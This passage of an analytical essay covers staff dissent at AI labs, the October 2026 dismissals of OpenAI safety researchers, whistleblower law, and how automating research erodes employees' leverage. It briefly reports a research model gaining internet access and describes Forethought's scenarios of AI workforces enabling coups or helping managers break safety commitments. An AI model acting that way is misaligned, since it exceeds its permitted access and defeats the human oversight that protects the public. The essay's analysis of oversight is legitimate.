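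Staff also had little success in February 2026, when their employers risked losing defence contracts by agreeing to their demands. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the government threatened to shut it out of defence work. About 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse too. The Google signatories were less than half a per cent of Alphabet's workforce. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. It later added wording against the surveillance of Americans, but customers and commentators had also objected, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

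The July 2026 statement contained no demands on employers, and some senior managers signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories explained that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, an explanation that also suits executives who don't want to slow down. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October, puts the number of signatories from the company at 394. If OpenAI had about 5,000 employees in July, about 8 per cent of them signed. A few signatories wanted to go further than the statement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government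 got involved.

Comparing what an employer would lose by agreeing with what it would lose by refusing explains these six cases better than the original explanation does. But famous cases are a poor test of either explanation, because they leave out requests that managers granted quietly, before anyone needed to write an open letter. Successful dissent may therefore be more common than the table suggests, especially on small matters.

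### Whether staff can take credit for the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work since the July statement. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The July statement's signatories wanted tools for slowing the whole industry together, but each company paused alone. Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses more directly than staff opinion does. The August pause came four weeks after the company admitted the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI stopped training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

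Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for a change caused by dissent from inside, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and within days Amodei argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). But Amodei had signed the July statement six weeks before Coxon left, so the resignation can't have first persuaded him that AI might have to slow down.

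Staff who stayed may have influenced the chief executive more than those who left. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hirschman thought voice was useful because managers learn from it what is wrong. Hubinger's reply gave the chief executive specific information of this kind, even if nobody was threatening to leave.

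Employees' influence is easier to trace in ideas than in decisions. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI so that safety can catch up, according to her letter with Korbak and Balesni. The July statement took its title from the word, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Wang therefore appears to have helped shape how the head of OpenAI's main rival described his policy. Showing that she or any other employee changed the policy itself would require better evidence, such as internal records of a delay that employees proposed and managers at first opposed.

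### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can still supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini. She also helped lead work on safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

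Korbak says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that a security guard walked him out of the building. The three argue in their letter that the investigation Korbak worked on had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time.

Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and coordinated with board members and senior executives. He wrote that OpenAI complained in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

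Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. The company had given her access to help with recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a model design that is harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

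OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it has not published details of the violations. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

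Much of both accounts could be true. People can break a rule in good faith, especially during an unprecedented investigation, and Wang accepts that she opened the email. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear when the three acted. The written policies in force at the time and the dates of the messages would largely settle this, and OpenAI presumably has both. It may have good reasons for not releasing them, such as employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. The three naturally describe their conduct favourably, but they can't rebut violations that OpenAI hasn't specified, which makes its account harder to check than theirs.

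OpenAI is unlikely to have dismissed Korbak and Balesni simply for wanting AI to slow down, because its own chief scientist and hundreds of other employees had publicly supported that too. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called AI development a "deadly race" in his comment on the July statement. At Anthropic, Hubinger was still leading his team when he agreed with Coxon. The companies seem to tolerate general warnings about the industry. But Korbak and Balesni also worked closely with outsiders who could check what OpenAI itself had done. That work is probably both more valuable to the public and more dangerous to the company than another open letter.

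OpenAI had been in similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, resembles Balesni's. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO, an American radio station.

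These cases could mean that OpenAI uses its workplace rules to get rid of critics. They could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI has valuable secrets to protect, and safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule. A fair test would be whether OpenAI also dismisses engineers outside the safety teams for mishandling similar information. If it usually only warns them, the innocent explanation would be much less likely.

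Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand, but there was no revolt like the one in November 2023. This time nobody had offered the whole staff jobs elsewhere, and most employees had lost nothing themselves. David Robinson resigned the same month, but over the company's safety culture in general.

The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off, or to break Altman's promise of 12 September that independent evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise. By November, new outside evaluators were working partly within the company, which suggests that this fear has not come true in its strongest form.

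Employees may not speak frankly to these evaluators if they fear dismissal. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks a candid conversation with an evaluator carries a 2 per cent risk of dismissal. Her expected loss from the conversation is then $60,000, whatever OpenAI's real reasons were in October. A clear rule, even a strict one, would reduce that loss because she would know which conversations were safe. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out such a rule, and the research leader's memo agreed with their recommendations.

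### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against some employees who report dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep employees who use it informed, which meets part of what the "right to warn" signatories wanted.

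Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably held jobs that SB 53 covers. But the law would be unlikely to protect a conversation with METR, however important the subject, because METR is not among the recipients it lists. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that concerns they raised with their own managers contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

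SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking some safety commitments is therefore illegal in California, and the law protects safety employees who report it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The European Union protects a wider range of disclosures. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who report inside their organisation or to the authorities, and some who go to the press, for example because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law. A researcher in San Francisco with an American contract may also find it hard to use against her employer.

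The United States has no equivalent national law for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report serious AI security weaknesses as well as violations of the law. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) describes an earlier Senate hearing on the subject, in September 2024. The witnesses included the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). In 2026, the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive on AI in a report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

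Coxon's resignation may have influenced senators more than the hearing did. Semafor's sources said that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because of the resignation, according to an article by LaCasse (2026) for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the bill passes, the resignation will have constrained AI developers more than the cost of replacing one engineer could. The bill would also constrain Anthropic's rivals, including those whose staff never complained.

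Some employees can rely on securities law in the meantime. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who tell a federal agency or a supervisor about fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, and it could cover a report that Anthropic had lied to investors about safety. OpenAI's employees will not have it until their company lists. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and it can pay these rewards for reports about private companies that deceive investors.

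New York City is considering a reward of its own. On 5 October 2026 the City Council heard from Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, according to the witness list in Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Coxon told the council that, on the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI. All three had left their companies, while the current employees on the list, including Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, represented their employers. One of them, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, said that the company should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control, a standard that OpenAI's staff can now cite to their managers.

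The council's proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The Speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current employees to come forward confidentially. A reward could make reporting misconduct worthwhile for an engineer at an ordinary firm, who in the earlier example expected to lose $30,000 by doing so. But if California gave a whistleblower 30 per cent of its maximum fine, she would receive $300,000, a fifth of the average OpenAI employee's stock award for 2025. Someone that well paid would need a share of a much larger fine, or good reason to believe that she could report misconduct without losing her job.

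## Whether researchers keep their leverage as AI does more of the research

In the earlier example, a lab that secretly skipped its safety tests lost 20 research leaders, which set it back by up to six months. OpenAI and Anthropic are now building AI that may be able to do much of those leaders' work. If it can, the same resignations might delay a model by only days, and managers would have little reason to fear them. But AI may also leave a few decisions to humans that all the other work has to wait for, and losing the people who make those decisions would then harm a lab more than it does now.

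### If AI can do everything researchers do

Research at an AI developer depends on human researchers, AI researchers (copies of a model that write code and run experiments) and computing power. In the simplest case there is plenty of computing power, and AI can do any task a person can. Research output is then

R = L + X

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the number of people it would take to match the AI's work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers, and 200 of them walk out over a broken promise. Its next model would have taken a year with everyone at work, and each month of delay costs $500 million, as before.

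| AI labour, in researchers | Output lost | Delay | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 3 months | $1.5 billion |
| 4,000 | 4 per cent | 2 weeks | $250 million |
| 9,000 | 2 per cent | 1 week | $120 million |

The 200 people do as much work as before, but that work is a smaller share of the total. The lab could even avoid the delay by renting more chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats this as a special case. In its general model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some. People do the rest, and help with the AI's tasks if they have time. Suppose the lab has AI labour worth 4,000 people. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the other 10 per cent won't keep 1,000 people busy, so those who stay can cover for those who leave, and the lab still loses only 4 per cent of its output. If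 AI can do only half the tasks, the walkout reduces output by about 15 per cent, using Tadepalli's value for how well extra work on one task makes up for less on another. Adding AI labour then raises the loss towards 20 per cent, because people become the scarcer input.

In 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, the supply of AI labour eventually limited research more than the tasks that only people could do. This is the worse case for staff. People would still be useful in such a lab, but mostly as additional labour, which more chips could replace.

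### If a few human decisions hold everything up

Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But the human researchers in the model are all alike, whereas in a real lab only a few may be good at judging which experiments are worth running.

In a hypothetical smaller lab, ten people choose the experiments and interpret the results, and each can handle ten experiments a month. Another 90 people write the code and run the experiments, at one each per month. The lab then acquires AI that can run 400 more a month.

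| Experiments per month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The ten can direct | 100 | 100 |
| The lab can carry out | 90 | 490 |
| Completed | 90 | 100 |
| Lost if two of the ten leave | 10 | 20 |
| Lost if 45 of the 90 leave | 45 | 0 |

Because of AI, two of the directors would now do twice as much damage by leaving, but half the engineers could leave and the lab would still run just as many experiments. Whether misconduct hurts the lab depends on whether ten people, who are probably also its best paid, object enough to leave.

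Demand for the other staff may rise before it collapses. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a research leader with a fixed amount of judgement and a team that carries out the work. AI makes the work cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it and needs more people for the parts that AI can't do. At the model's benchmark values, where AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, the team more than doubles by the time AI does half the tasks, peaks at about 6.5 times its original size when AI does 93 per cent, and then shrinks until only the leader is left. Data on academic teams up to 2025 show no detectable effect of AI on their size, though few researchers were using AI agents by then. If Fourie is right, staff could feel increasingly secure until shortly before they lost their leverage.

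Computing power might limit research instead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power in one model, but not in a second that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. If the second model is right, a lab could lose a fifth of its researchers and run about as many experiments as before, provided the rest could keep the chips in use, so its staff would have little leverage even if AI never replaced them.

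### How much of the work AI does now

AI already does much of the routine engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents did less work than humans until June, but by mid-August did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Fewer researchers there were asking colleagues for technical help, and one support team had stopped holding office hours.

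These agents still need supervision. When agents at OpenAI successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks required at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI reported that agents could finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks related to running its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A lab that lost most of its engineers today would have too few people to correct its agents.

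People have kept more control over the direction of research. High-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write. Anthropic had Claude suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can evidently catch some of the researchers' mistakes, but it doesn't yet match their best decisions.

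That test used models from April or earlier. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). How far people have given up directing this work depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

Staff who judge whether a model is fit to release have a different kind of leverage from those who write the code needed to train it. A lab can release a model without an honest opinion on its safety, so safety staff can hold up a release only if a law or company rule requires their approval, however good their judgement is. AI can do some safety research. Anthropic set Claude agents a problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had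 chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its own documents. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI's plan is vaguer. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect that AI may by then do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, while people decide what is worth doing. OpenAI could therefore meet its target and still depend on a few people for direction. OpenAI says it has already met its earlier target of an automated research "intern" by September 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60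 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The labs are still competing hard for researchers such as Noam Shazeer and Lilian Weng. These hires don't show which model is right, because a lab might want a researcher either for judgement that AI will never match or for help in finishing the AI that will replace them.

### Misconduct without accomplices

A manager who wants to falsify a safety test usually needs other people to run it, write it up and keep quiet. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that this kind of dependence has always been an important check on leaders. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Leaders with a capable enough AI workforce would not need them, and could also break a strike by replacing the strikers with AI.

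One of Forethought's scenarios would be worrying even without a coup. A lab trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions, but management argues that this would harm productivity, so the system refuses only illegal ones. Many safety commitments are voluntary, so an AI trained this way would help its employer break them.

As at the battery maker, losing people also means losing potential witnesses. Suppose 1,000 employees know enough to recognise that their lab has broken a promise, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

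AI systems might also refuse, and Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and to reject attempts to give future models secret loyalties. But copies of the same model are likely to behave alike. A manager who words an order so that one copy accepts it may get them all to cooperate, whereas 1,000 employees would each have to be persuaded or kept unaware.

How much restraint a lab would lose as AI takes over research depends on how often its people would have refused. Even the scrupulous participants in Schneider and colleagues' experiments often offered to do dishonest work. Forethought stresses that its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and it expects militaries and governments to examine such systems closely. But an AI developer could use its own models internally with much less scrutiny.

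A leader who does without people also takes a risk, because nobody else is there to check that the AI is following his orders and not pursuing some goal of its own. Even an unscrupulous leader therefore has a reason to keep some human overseers, though he would presumably prefer obedient ones.

### Binding rules and human witnesses

Staff could use their leverage while they have it. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely, May 2026) argues that researchers at the leading labs are working to make themselves replaceable, and will lose their power before everyone else does. It was written after Google DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise. They wanted an independent ethics body, a commitment not to build technology meant to cause harm, and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep making minor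 updates but avoid work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini.

A research strike would hurt an AI developer most if the strikers were the people who choose what to try next. A strike by engineers whose work AI agents can do would have less effect, and managers might not notice it.

A company may break a promise it makes to staff today once they lose the ability to punish it for doing so. In the first table, a walkout costs the lab $1.5 billion when it has no AI labour and $120 million when it has AI labour equivalent to 9,000 researchers. If keeping a promise costs $500 million, the lab will agree to it while it has no AI labour, then break it once AI can do the work of 9,000 researchers.

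DeepMind's founders had plenty of leverage when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but even a written contract did not preserve what they won. According to Lovely, the contract barred military use of DeepMind's technology and put any artificial general intelligence under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. Google has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work.

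Rules are more likely to last if someone other than the staff can enforce them. Forethought favours government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, because a company's leaders can't remove these on their own. It also wants outside auditors to examine models for secret loyalties. Employees who now have leverage could press for such arrangements, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did when they asked for government help.

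The other reply is that people will remain useful as witnesses and overseers after they stop being useful as researchers. Anthropic expects most human effort to move to oversight and verification if AI comes to build its own successors. Overseers need only access and a willingness to speak out in order to expose misconduct, not rare skills. But if just 20 people were left, each would need about a 5 per cent chance of speaking out to match the 63 per cent chance of exposure with 1,000 employees. That is 50 times each employee's original chance, so the overseers would need strong legal protection and preferably an employer other than the developer. If no model could be released without their signatures, they could also delay the company by refusing to sign.

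### How to tell whether leverage is falling

The share of a lab's research budget that goes to staff gives a first indication of researchers' leverage. If a lab could get more research per dollar from chips than from people, it would move money to chips until an extra dollar on either bought the same amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's share of spending then equals its proportional effect on output. It cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, losing 3 per cent of its researchers would reduce a lab's research effort by about 1 per cent. If the share fell to a tenth, the same loss would reduce it by 0.3 per cent. A rising share would suggest that people had become the bottleneck.

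This only works for small losses, and an average can hide a few people whom the lab can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power. One could measure leverage by asking how much progress they would lose with a fifth fewer researchers.

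The companies have some of the needed figures. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no lab has published how much it spends on AI labour compared with people. It would also help if OpenAI kept publishing its figures on human interventions and high-level planning. If interventions became rare, engineers would be losing leverage, but research directors would keep theirs unless agents also took over the planning.

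Another possible measure is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* describes as the point at which the company's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. A lab that paid its researchers $1 billion a year would not normally spend $5 billion a year on AI to do the same work, but it could pay that rate for a few months to survive a strike. Its researchers could therefore lose most of their leverage while they all still had their jobs.
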